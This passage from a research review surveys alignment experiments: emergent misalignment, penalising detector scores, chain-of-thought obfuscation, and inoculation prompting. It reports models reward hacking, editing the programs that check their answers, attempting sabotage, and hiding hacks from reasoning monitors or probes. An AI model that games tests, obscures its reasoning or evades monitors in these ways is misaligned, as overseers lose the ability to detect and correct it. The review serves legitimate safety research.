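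A different training schedule might find a better-aligned solution with an equally low loss, if one existed. To look for such a solution, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. They varied how the step size changed over time, using smooth declines, repeated restarts and several kinds of cycle. They then looked for runs that had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than another run.

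The largest such advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on a 24-question test, but it shrank to about 2 points on 320 questions about harmful topics and about 4 on 200 everyday questions. Runs with lower training loss generally produced more misalignment. The search covered only one model and one data set, and a schedule changes how training moves through weight space without changing which solutions have low loss. The result is still what one would expect from Soligo and colleagues' measurements, because the narrow solution they found had a higher loss and would not have counted as a success in this search.

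Rao, Gong and colleagues questioned how robust the phenomenon is in *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026). They trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and sound financial advice. Training on the risky advice caused broad misalignment. About 40 examples of sound advice then seemed to remove it, and further training on risky advice didn't bring it back. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, returning to the risky advice made the model misaligned again, so the lasting improvement was largely an artefact of answer length.

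Rao and colleagues also failed to confirm an internal warning sign reported in earlier work, a sudden turn in the direction of the fine-tuned weights when misalignment sets in. They saw one such turn, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour and didn't recur in later rounds. They used one model and mainly one data set. Because they didn't compare narrow with general solutions, their results weaken claims about quick cures and internal warning signs more than the claim that the general solution is easier to learn.

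*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), a benchmark paper, cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same outputs, and that the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Soligo and colleagues needed a judge to decide which of their models was narrow and which was general. Their efficiency and stability measures are less exposed to this problem because they use only the loss on the medical data.

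## Experiments that penalise what a detector reports

Many unwanted behaviours are easy to recognise but hard to define with a formula. Developers can instead train a detector, such as a probe on the model's activations or a second language model acting as judge, and penalise the model when the detector's score is high. Training then lowers the score but may not reduce the behaviour.

### Two ways to lower a score

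Suppose a linear probe gives pirate text a score of +2 and plain text a score of −2, and classifies anything above zero as pirate. The developer adds a loss of max(0, 1 + z), where z is the score, so the loss is 3 on pirate text and zero on any text that scores −1 or less. Training can lower this loss by making the model write less pirate text, or by shifting all the activations by −3 along the probe's direction. After that shift, pirate text scores −1 and plain text −5, so the loss is zero, but the model writes as much pirate text as before.

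After this shift, the two kinds of text are still 4 units apart. A new probe fitted to the shifted activations would put its threshold halfway between them and score pirate text at +2 again. A constant shift therefore works only against a probe that stays fixed. Moving the two kinds of text closer together would weaken a new probe too, but it would also make the model worse at any other task that needs the distinction.

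Which change training makes depends partly on how the score reaches the weights. Let y be a sampled answer, r(y) its reward for the task, $h_\theta(y)$ the activations that a model with weights θ computes on it, D the detector and λ the strength of the penalty. The developer wants to maximise the average of r(y) − λD(h_θ(y)), and the exact gradient of that average has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \lambda D)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta D(h_\theta(y))\big]$$

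The first part makes whole answers more or less likely. The second keeps the answer the same and changes the activations that produce it. A developer who backpropagates through a probe uses the second part, sending gradients through the detector into the model. Reinforcement learning normally uses only the first part and treats each answer's score as a fixed number. If the detector reads only text, or reads the activations of a frozen copy of the model, the second part is zero because the score of a given answer doesn't depend on the weights being trained.

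### Removing demographic information from text

Researchers met this problem years ago, when they tried to make text classifiers blind to the race, gender or age of a text's author. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small recurrent network that turned each tweet into a list of numbers, called an encoding. One classifier used the encoding for the main task, which was to predict the tweet's mood or whether it mentioned another user. Another classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same encoding. The adversary learned in the usual way, but its gradient changed sign before it reached the network. The network therefore learned to help the main task and hinder the adversary:

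$$\min_{h,\,c}\; L(c(h(x)),\, y) - L(adv(h(x)),\, z)$$

Here h is the network that produces the encoding, c is the classifier for the main task, y is the correct answer to that task and z is the demographic attribute.

Both groups were equally common in the data, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50 per cent. In the mood task, the adversary's accuracy on race soon fell to about 50 per cent and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data it was 49.0 per cent, and a developer watching this number would have concluded that the information was gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a fresh classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the same encodings. It reached 56.0 per cent, and 59.7 per cent on tweets that had played no part in the earlier training. The other combinations gave similar results:

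| Main task and attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversarial training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Mood, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversarial training removed some of the information. In the mood task, the fresh classifier's lead over guessing fell from 14.5 points to 6.0, but the training also lowered accuracy on the task itself by 2.7 points. For gender, the lead hardly changed.

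The adversary kept learning throughout, so the network wasn't just exploiting an outdated classifier. The adversary probably did worse than the fresh classifier because it had to keep adjusting to a changing network, while the fresh classifier trained on a fixed one. The adversary's low accuracy therefore didn't show that the encodings were free of dialect information. Dialect also shows in many words and constructions at once, making it an example of the many weak features described earlier. Elazar and Goldberg found that the tweets which fresh classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words than the tweets they got right only by chance, and suggest that training updated those words too seldom to remove the dialect information from them.

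Stronger adversaries didn't solve the problem. Using five adversaries cut the fresh classifier's accuracy on race in the mood task to 54.8 per cent, but its accuracy was slightly higher with two adversaries than with one. With ten, the network could no longer learn the main task. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties helped in some settings and made results worse in others. Elazar and Goldberg advise never trusting the adversary's own score and always checking with a classifier trained afterwards.

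### Probes that follow the model

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) used the same check on language models and came to a more hopeful conclusion. The researchers trained models by passing gradients through probes for harmfulness or dishonesty. At each step the model wrote answers, the probes scored the activations on every token, and the loss was max(0, 1 + z), as in the pirate example, plus a KL penalty on harmless requests. For harmfulness, they used a version of Llama 3 8B whose tendency to refuse had been removed, and Mistral 7B, which had no safeguards to begin with.

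When the probes stayed fixed, the loss fell to zero but the models remained harmful. They all stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which scores how much usable help a model gives with harmful requests. As with the constant shift, the activations had crossed the probe's boundary without a change in behaviour.

The researchers then refitted the probes after every update, using the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless texts, to keep up with changes in how the model represented harmful text. This time harmfulness fell substantially, and the selected models kept at least 95 per cent of their scores on general tests. The method also improved honesty. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, the honesty score of Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several at once.

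New probes could still detect both properties after training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.85 and 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models, and 0.98 or 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. This counts as a success because the aim was to change what the model does while keeping the means to inspect it, and a model can still benefit from recognising harmful requests it no longer helps with. Elazar and Goldberg would have called the same result a failure, because they wanted to remove the information.

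In the harmlessness experiments, the trained models openly refused at most 1 per cent of harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The probe loss defines only what the activations should not look like, so a model could satisfy it by producing nonsense. Answers in the honesty experiments, however, stayed coherent.

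One attempt to reverse the new behaviour had little effect. Deleting the direction that controls refusal raised the harmfulness of the standard Llama model from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed that of the probe-trained models by between −0.03 and +0.07. These models hardly ever refused, so there was little refusal to delete. The experiment did not test retraining, and it does not show whether the models still have the harmful knowledge.

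### Detectors that only score the answers

Reinforcement learning does not act directly on a model's activations, but it can still change them. Wong, Engels and Nanda found this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming tasks with a loophole in the grading, and deducted reward when a probe or a judge flagged a hack. They ran every experiment with ten random seeds, and most runs still ended in hacking. The model first settled on hacks that the probe had misjudged from the start. Later, the probe's scores changed even on identical text. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.24 lower with the trained model's activations than with the original model's. The cause is unclear. An update that makes low-scoring answers more likely may also change activations that other answers share, and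 nothing in the reward prevents this.

A detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training. Wong and colleagues built artificial detectors that gave the correct verdict except in a fixed share of cases, chosen at random. Those with 70 or 90 per cent accuracy did as well as or better than real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern to learn. The reward values explain much of this. A successful hack earned 3.5 points, with a 3-point penalty if it was flagged. With a detector that catches 90 per cent of hacks, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average, whereas an honest attempt earns about 1.25. If the honest figure stays the same, hacking earns more on average once the detector catches fewer than three quarters of hacks, and a real detector can fall below that level during training.

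Dropping the flagged answers from training, instead of penalising them, kept the probe's scores from drifting. It did not prevent hacking, because the model could still learn from hacks the probe missed.

Suppression worked much better when Wong and colleagues improved the design. They made the detectors more sensitive, added easier problems so that honest attempts succeeded more often, and used a stronger judge. When the detector was a probe, they also dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them. In a medical task where the model could earn points by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, it then did so no more often than a model trained without the loophole, whichever detector they used. In a task of writing short biographies, the improved judge completely stopped the model from padding the text with invented facts. The improved probe reduced this padding only slightly, because it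 detected 68 per cent of the bad examples in its own training data but only about 30 per cent of those that appeared during reinforcement learning.

The quality of the detector also matters when the unwanted behaviour is lying. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) closely examines one example in which a lie detector's verdict depended heavily on whether the response was true, but also to some extent on irrelevant features of the response. Training against such a detector rewards both honesty and the irrelevant features, and which of them the model learns depends on which is easier to change.

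### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or CoT, before they answer. Developers value this text because models often state openly in it what they are about to do. *CoT Monitoring*, a study by OpenAI, used an ordinary language model to monitor the reasoning of a more advanced model during the latter's training, and found it very effective at spotting reward hacking. The obvious next step is to penalise what the monitor finds, and a training run at Google shows a possible result.

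Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run outside any production model, in which a penalty for hacking reached the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a page of forum posts, quotes the figures. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

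If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So the reasoning still mentioned the hack in most cases, but in far fewer words. This is displacement, but it is a contested case because the reward for hacking drove it.

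In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes the penalty a more likely cause of the change in wording than a tendency for models to stop discussing a hack once it becomes routine. The comparison does not show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, which the task reward alone may have produced. Two runs are also too few to show how much the figures would vary if Google repeated the experiment, and the size of the effect may differ in a larger model.

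OpenAI accidentally graded written reasoning in some of its reinforcement learning, with less clear results than Google's run. OpenAI presented evidence that this did not damage the reasoning's value for monitoring, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the company's analysis. The difference from Google's run may come from the models. Cheng points out that Gemini models, even weaker ones, generally have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models. If so, the same penalty could change a Gemini model's wording more easily.

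Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning more than once. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research argues that such incidents make it harder to tell how well aligned the resulting models are. Observers might miss bad behaviour, or might see it but wrongly think it unintentional because the reasoning looks innocent. Later models that learn from the reasoning of earlier ones could inherit the problem. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report relies little on written reasoning, so the incidents weaken its published safety case less than they otherwise might.

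Hiding the reasoning from the grader does not fully protect the reasoning from the effects of a penalty. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on small artificial tasks, reports that penalising a property in the answer alone also removed it from the reasoning, even when the property mattered for solving the task. The same weights produce both texts, so an update that discourages a phrase in one also discourages it in the other. Silent hacking can also arise without any detector. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with a KL penalty learned to hack while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The KL penalty favours text that the original model would have written, and the original model's reasoning was about solving problems. Either effect could occur in a production run, so a high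 rate of silent hacks is not by itself evidence that someone penalised the reasoning.

### Making reasoning informative again

Some of the damage appears to be reversible. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a further round of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer. The model writes n pairs of reasoning z and answer o for the same prompt x, and each pair earns

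$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\Big)\right]$$

where |o| is the length of the answer. The reward compares how likely the answer is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after all the reasoning in the group. Take a one-token answer with a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the reasoning makes no difference to the answer, the reward is zero.

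This training uses no detector, so the model cannot learn to satisfy one. It could still earn the reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning. To discourage that, Anwar and colleagues limit how much training can change the answers the model gives after a given piece of reasoning.

In one test they started from a 7-billion-parameter model that hacked programming tasks and, after training against a monitor, no longer revealed this in its reasoning. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4 per cent of the hacks and wrongly flagged 2.9 per cent of the other solutions. After the new training, the monitor caught 37.4 per cent of the hacks, with a false-alarm rate of 3.9 per cent. Without the limit on private meanings, it caught 54.5 per cent, but the false-alarm rate rose to 20.1 per cent. Rewarding longer reasoning alone, up to about the same length, raised detection to only 3.9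 per cent.

Nearly two thirds of the remaining hacks still escaped the monitor. Anwar and colleagues also point out that reasoning can become more informative either because the model reveals the strategy it already had or because it switches to one that it describes openly. The trained model genuinely solved 48.6 per cent of tasks, more than any alternative in this comparison, which suggests that at least some of the improvement came from switching.

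### Rewards from a frozen copy

Goodfire's main evidence for its own approach comes from an attempt to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that a model invents. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, questions that call for long factual answers, and had a stronger model with web search check the claims. They used these labels to train two probes to find factual claims in a text and detect which were false. When the probes flag a claim, the model must maintain, retract or correct it in a separate context. Two more probes grade the retraction or correction, and the reward is their score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

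Goodfire's reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text written by the model in training. The probes are also frozen, and no gradient flows through them or the copy. If the model in training shifts its own activations without changing its text, the reward stays the same. In the harmfulness experiment, the fixed probes instead read the changing activations of the model in training, and gradients flowed through the probes.

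The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model on 999 test questions. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own summary of the work, divides this number into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into the text prevent later errors | 35 |
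| Corrections and retractions fix individual claims | 12.5 |

Only the first part is a change in the model that would remain without the probes. The second depends on probes that run while the model writes, and much of it needs no training. When Goodfire inserted corrections written by the untrained model, the second part alone came to 24.9 points and the total reduction was about 31 per cent, which is more than half of the headline figure. The third part includes using the probes to choose the best of 32 attempted corrections.

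The 10 points also came from a reward for handling flagged claims well, not from a penalty on hallucinations. The model became more careful in its first drafts as a by-product. A direct penalty on false claims might have had a larger effect, or might have put more pressure on the probes.

More importantly for this question, probes trained on the original model's activations worked equally well on the trained model's, well enough to choose among its corrections. Goodfire gives two reasons. First, the gradient cannot pass through the probes, so the model learns to write text that scores well instead of producing activations that do. Second, changing the behaviour turned out to be much easier than changing the representations. Prasad and colleagues add that the two models share a starting point, and that earlier work found that post-training leaves most of a model's internal structure in place.

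The first reason is valid for this experiment, because nothing in the training rewarded a shift in the activations. For the same reason, the result doesn't show that a probe would keep working if training did reward such a shift. A frozen copy also doesn't stop the model from earning the reward with text that exploits the probe's mistakes. This did not visibly happen, which may be due to good probes or to the amount of training. The run had about 360 steps and cost about $2,500, which would have paid for only three to five steps with the fact-checking model as grader. In an essay for Goodfire, McGrath reports that the approach holds up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, while the company calls the result "only a first data point" in its summary.

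Set beside the other experiments with probes, the frozen copy is the gentlest design:

| What the probe reads | Do gradients pass through it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training, probe fixed | Yes | Score fell, harmful behaviour stayed |
| Model in training, probe refitted after each update | Yes | Behaviour improved, fresh probes still worked |
| Model in training, probe fixed | No | Most runs still hacked, probe scores drifted |
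| Frozen copy, probe fixed | No | Modest change in behaviour, probe stayed accurate |

The experiments used different models and behaviours, so the table can't show that the design alone caused the differences. No one has yet compared all four on the same task.

### The dispute over interpretability in training

Many safety researchers think that developers should not train on the output of such tools. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called doing so "the most forbidden technique". Long quotes the rule in *can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique*, under which a developer may train on a model's final output but never on the method that produced it or on the technique used to inspect that method. People use the inspection technique to find out whether a model is misbehaving, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it.

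Critics of Goodfire's programme object, as mentioned earlier, that the training pressure shifts to whatever the tools miss. They argue that a developer would be safe only with a complete and correct account of every part of the model, which nobody has. Without one, the pressure does the most harm where the tools detect nothing, while the tools' readings keep improving.

The fixed probes and the Gemini run fit this argument well. The refitted probes fit it less well, because training pushed against them at every step and a fresh probe could still detect the property about as accurately as before. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents this as evidence against a categorical ban, and agrees with an essay by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind that both the benefits and the risks deserve more research. Following the rule also provides less safety than it appears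 to, because training on outputs alone can make the written reasoning less informative too.

Some defenders of the general idea point to human compassion. People feel for a friend they believe is suffering, even one far away, so the brain's reward system seems to respond to something inside a learned model of the world. Yet compassion doesn't normally fade with age, as it should if learning always weakened such a signal. The signal may therefore be able to survive continued learning, but the example doesn't show how to build one that does in a neural network.

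McGrath accepts that using interpretability in training is in tension with Goodfire's aim of also using it as a final test of whether a model is safe. The essay proposes to keep some tools for training and others for testing only. Training tools have to use little compute because they run at every step, while testing happens once, before release, and can use slow and thorough methods. For example, developers could use sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features, in training and reserve activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations, for the test. McGrath calls all such solutions hypothetical for now, and concedes in a footnote that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts. If training makes a model violate that assumption, those tools could all fail together.

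So the proposal depends on whether training against one tool also spoils the others, and there is a little evidence that it does for judges that read only text. Wong and colleagues found that training against one such judge lowered its accuracy by 43 per cent and that of three judges not used in training by 30 to 34 per cent, though they caution that all four may have been too weak. The results for probes were better. In the 2018 experiment, a new classifier could detect what the adversary had missed, and in the 2026 experiment, new probes could detect harmfulness. But the researchers fitted these new probes after training, using examples with known labels, which a developer who suspects an unknown behaviour would not have.

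A tool reserved for testing can also gradually lose its independence. If a model fails the test, the developer will presumably change something, train again and release the version that passes. Picking one version out of ten is very weak selection compared with thousands of gradient steps, but it still favours models whose unwanted behaviour the test misses.

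## Changing what the training data ask for: inoculation prompting

A penalty discourages a behaviour that the training data or the reward may still reinforce. Inoculation prompting is meant to remove that conflict by changing the training prompts. The developer adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, fine-tunes on the same answers, and leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Two research groups developed the idea independently and published it under the same name in October 2025.

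### Spanish in capital letters

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the method on an artificial task in *Inoculation Prompting*. They had a language model rewrite worked solutions to school maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on this data, it answered unrelated questions that way too.

To teach a model the capitals but not the Spanish, Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example's system prompt (the instructions that precede the user's question) and left the questions and answers unchanged. After fine-tuning, they removed the sentence and tested the model on 100 general chat prompts. It hardly ever spoke Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When the added sentence instead told the model to capitalise, it learned to speak Spanish with almost no capitals. Neither combination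 appeared in the training answers.

The method also worked when the two traits never appeared together. A model trained on solutions written half in Spanish and half in French answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. When the Spanish solutions came with an instruction to speak Spanish and the French ones came with no instruction, the model reliably answered in French.

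Inoculation didn't always fully separate the two traits. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it capitalise less, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. In Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, 35 per cent of answers were in capitalised English under one neutral system prompt and 75 per cent under another that asked for concise answers. The measured success of inoculation therefore depends partly on which neutral prompt the tester uses.

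### Why asking for a trait weakens the lesson

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model's general behaviour to change. The pirate solutions from the first section show how this could work. Without an instruction, the model gives "Arr" a probability of 0.02, so the loss is 3.9 and training pushes that token's score up with a strength of 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. If adding "You talk like a pirate" to the prompt raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.1 and the push becomes about ten times weaker. The numbers in the solution are still as hard to predict as before, so the push to learn the maths is unchanged.

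Inoculation prompting makes a contested behaviour nearly dormant. The data still contain the pirate talk, but the prompt already leads the model to predict it, so most of the prediction error that would drive the model to learn it disappears.

Bhalla and colleagues express the same idea in terms of reward. Let C₀ be the neutral prompt and C_s the prompt with the added instruction. With r for the reward that the training signal implies under the neutral prompt, the reward left over for the update is

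$$r_{\text{left}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi_0(y|x,C_s) - \log \pi_0(y|x,C_0)\big]$$

where π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the KL penalty, as before. Suppose training would make a pirate answer 80 times more likely, and the instruction alone makes it 40 times more likely. Only a factor of 2 remains for the weights to supply, and the reward for that answer falls from 4.4β to 0.7β.

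The other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), sketched a model that predicts how much of a trait remains after training. Let T(M, C) be how strongly model M shows a trait under prompt C, M₀ the model before training and M′ the model after training with the instruction. They assume that training brings the trait to the level T* that the data or reward favours, but only under the prompt used in training. A fraction k of the change carries over to the neutral prompt. Then

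$$T(M', C_0) = T(M_0, C_0) + k\,\big[T^* - T(M_0, C_s)\big]$$

Suppose a model scores 10 out of 100 for flattery, the training answers score 80, and k is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning takes the model to 80. If an instruction already brings the untrained model to 70, training under it adds only 10 points, and the model ends at 20. If the instruction brings it to 85, training subtracts 5 points, and the model ends at 5, below where it started.

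The same formula applies to traits a developer wants to keep. If the instruction elicits a wanted trait at the level shown in the data, the model has nothing left to learn about that trait either. Wichers and colleagues saw this when they trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful. Inoculating against playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be warm. When they used playful and brief answers instead, inoculating against brevity removed nearly all the brevity and preserved almost all the playfulness.

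They estimated k from 32 combinations of training data, instruction and trait. It was consistently close to 1, though somewhat lower for large changes. A k of 1 means training changes the trait by the same amount with and without the instruction.

### Four kinds of flawed training data

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on four tasks in which the training answers taught something useful along with something unwanted. In the coding task, every training solution just returned the value that the one visible test expected. With two of the four inoculation prompts, Qwen 2 7B still solved more problems correctly after training than before, presumably because it learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacked solutions.

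In a second task, Llama 3 8B learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score, a pattern that was reversed in the test data. The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false pattern. For sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), Gemma 2B trained on maths conversations in which the user was always right. Most prompts that stated or implied this reduced the model's agreement with wrong answers. Qwen 2 7B trained on 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies from an online debating forum. With four of five inoculation prompts, it produced less harassment than a model that only received a safety instruction at test time.

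If the explanation is right, instructions that elicit a behaviour more strongly before training should also inoculate better. The correlations between the two support this:

| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Inoculation prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | Asks for such code | 0.57 |
| Rating reviews by whether they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Describes the pattern | 0.90 |
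| Agreeing with wrong answers | Gemma 2B Instruct | Treats the user's solution as correct | 0.57 |
| Harassing replies | Qwen 2 7B | Asks for a mean reply | 0.69 |

A correlation of 0.57 means that elicitation strength accounts for only about a third of the variation in how well prompts inoculate. Small changes in wording also matter. A prompt telling the model to behave as if the user's solution were right lost much of its effect when "Respond" replaced "Behave". The explanation also doesn't cover a fifth case well. None of the coding prompts made the untrained Qwen 2 model hack, yet several inoculated it. The prompts may have raised the probability of a hack without making it likely enough to appear in samples, or the model may have learned to associate hacking with the instruction early in training.

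Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, repeated three of the four tasks on newer open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. They used a later variant of the method that adds clean examples to the training data. The scores below come from prompts that don't ask for the unwanted behaviour:

| Measure | Model | Not inoculated | Inoculated, with clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
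| Hard-coded solutions | Qwen | 96.3% | 4.9% |
| | Gemma | 98.5% | 5.3% |
| | OLMo | 87.1% | 5.7% |
| Agreement with wrong answers | Qwen | 29.8% | 17.7% |
| | OLMo | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| Harassment score (0–100) | Qwen | 24.7 | 18.2 |
| | Gemma | 22.8 | 19.5 |
| | OLMo | 8.8 | 20.3 |

The method almost eliminated hard-coding but had much less effect on sycophancy and harassment, and one model became more abusive. Some of the reduction in hard-coding may be due to the clean examples, which make up a quarter of the training data in the variant's standard form.

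Developers often won't know which of their examples are flawed, so Wichers and colleagues also inoculated models on data that didn't contain the unwanted behaviour. This didn't significantly harm performance on the tasks, though it made the model trained on forum replies worse at following instructions. The protection from inoculation seemed to weaken with longer training in two of the four tasks.

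### Emergent misalignment and control prompts

Inoculation can also target emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on reward hacking and on answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three made the model misaligned more generally. Training with the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this in every case. The models still showed the narrow behaviour without the sentence, so inoculation hadn't just stopped them from learning. Measurements inside such models suggest that a general change fits the bad examples more easily than a narrow one. The sentence supplies the general part during training, so training only has to change the weights to produce the rest.

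A different training prompt might reduce misalignment merely by making training and testing less alike, so Tan and colleagues compared several prompts on the insecure code. Telling the model that its code often has a subtle error reduced misalignment. A placebo prompt with almost the same wording, but only about users often asking for code, did not, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

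In another experiment, they first taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then fine-tuned it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice". Afterwards, the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage but used the same prompt, the model spoke German as Bob. The prompt therefore kept German from spreading to Bob only because the model already connected Alice with German. A similar experiment with capital letters gave a weaker result.

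In one experiment, however, the prompt's effect seems to have depended on the word "owl" rather than on the prompt's meaning. Tan and colleagues also trained models on number lists written by a model that had been told to love owls, and the trained models then named the owl as their favourite animal about 25 per cent of the time, up from about 10. A prompt about hating owls was as effective at preventing this increase as one about loving owls, but a prompt about loving birds did not prevent it.

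*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports results for three models with 6.9 billion parameters each, including two whose pretraining included data chosen to encourage good behaviour. Strong inoculation lowered the rate of emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent in all three, and prompts that elicited the trait worked better than placebo prompts.

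### Reinforcement learning and use at Anthropic

In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model knowledge of possible reward hacks and trained it with reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real coding environments. The model learned to hack, and then showed broader misalignment, including attempts at sabotage. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to carry out a series of actions.

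When the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, the model still hacked, but this led to less misalignment in its other behaviour. According to *Inoculation Adapters*, inoculation reduced the emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. Hacking when the instructions allow it doesn't imply a general disregard for what people want, so a model trained to do it needn't learn that disregard.

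Anthropic has since used the method on released models. Africa and Holmes cite the company's risk reports of February and April 2026, which describe using inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup against misaligned generalisation in Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders cannot tell from these descriptions how much inoculation contributed to either model's behaviour.

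Results on reward hacking itself are mixed. According to Africa and Holmes, earlier work by Wong, Engels and Nanda found only partial protection in reinforcement learning. On a coding task in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without protection hacked in 49.8 per cent of cases under its training prompt. Inoculated models hacked in 23 to 45 per cent, depending on which of four system prompts the researchers used in testing, with margins of 10 to 17 points. The paper's own method suppressed hacking under all four prompts, including the training prompt, and kept the gain in accuracy.

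*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a much cleaner result on arithmetic puzzles in which a model can cheat by changing the program that checks its answer. Two Qwen models trained with an instruction that pointed to the loophole cheated nearly 100 per cent of the time when given that instruction and almost never without it.

Part of the difference may come from how often the instruction makes the model hack during training. In reinforcement learning, a request for hacks leads the model to explore more of them. As shown earlier, the push towards a rewarded behaviour with probability p is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is about 0.01 at p = 0.01 and 0.25 at p = 0.5, so an instruction that raises the hack rate from 1% to 50% makes the push about 25 times stronger. The push becomes weak again only when nearly every answer is a hack. The calculation covers learning under the training prompt,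 not how much of it carries over to other prompts, but it suggests that an instruction that elicits hacks only half the time may be worse than no instruction.

A variant called recontextualisation avoids this extra exploration. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and training then pairs those answers with a prompt that permits it. The permissive prompt inoculates against any hacks that still occur, but doesn't cause additional ones.

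Changing a model's general beliefs may not substitute for changing its prompts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on synthetic documents does not inoculate a model against emergent misalignment from reward hacking. The inoculation prompts used for comparison were explicit, and one included the words "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case."

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

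Inoculated behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Tan and colleagues examined models trained on insecure code that a user had requested for teaching purposes, a context that acts much like an inoculation prompt. The models seemed aligned under the default prompt, but with the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", they gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions a small fraction of the time. The original model didn't do this under the same prompt, so the fine-tuning must have linked the prompt to misaligned answers.

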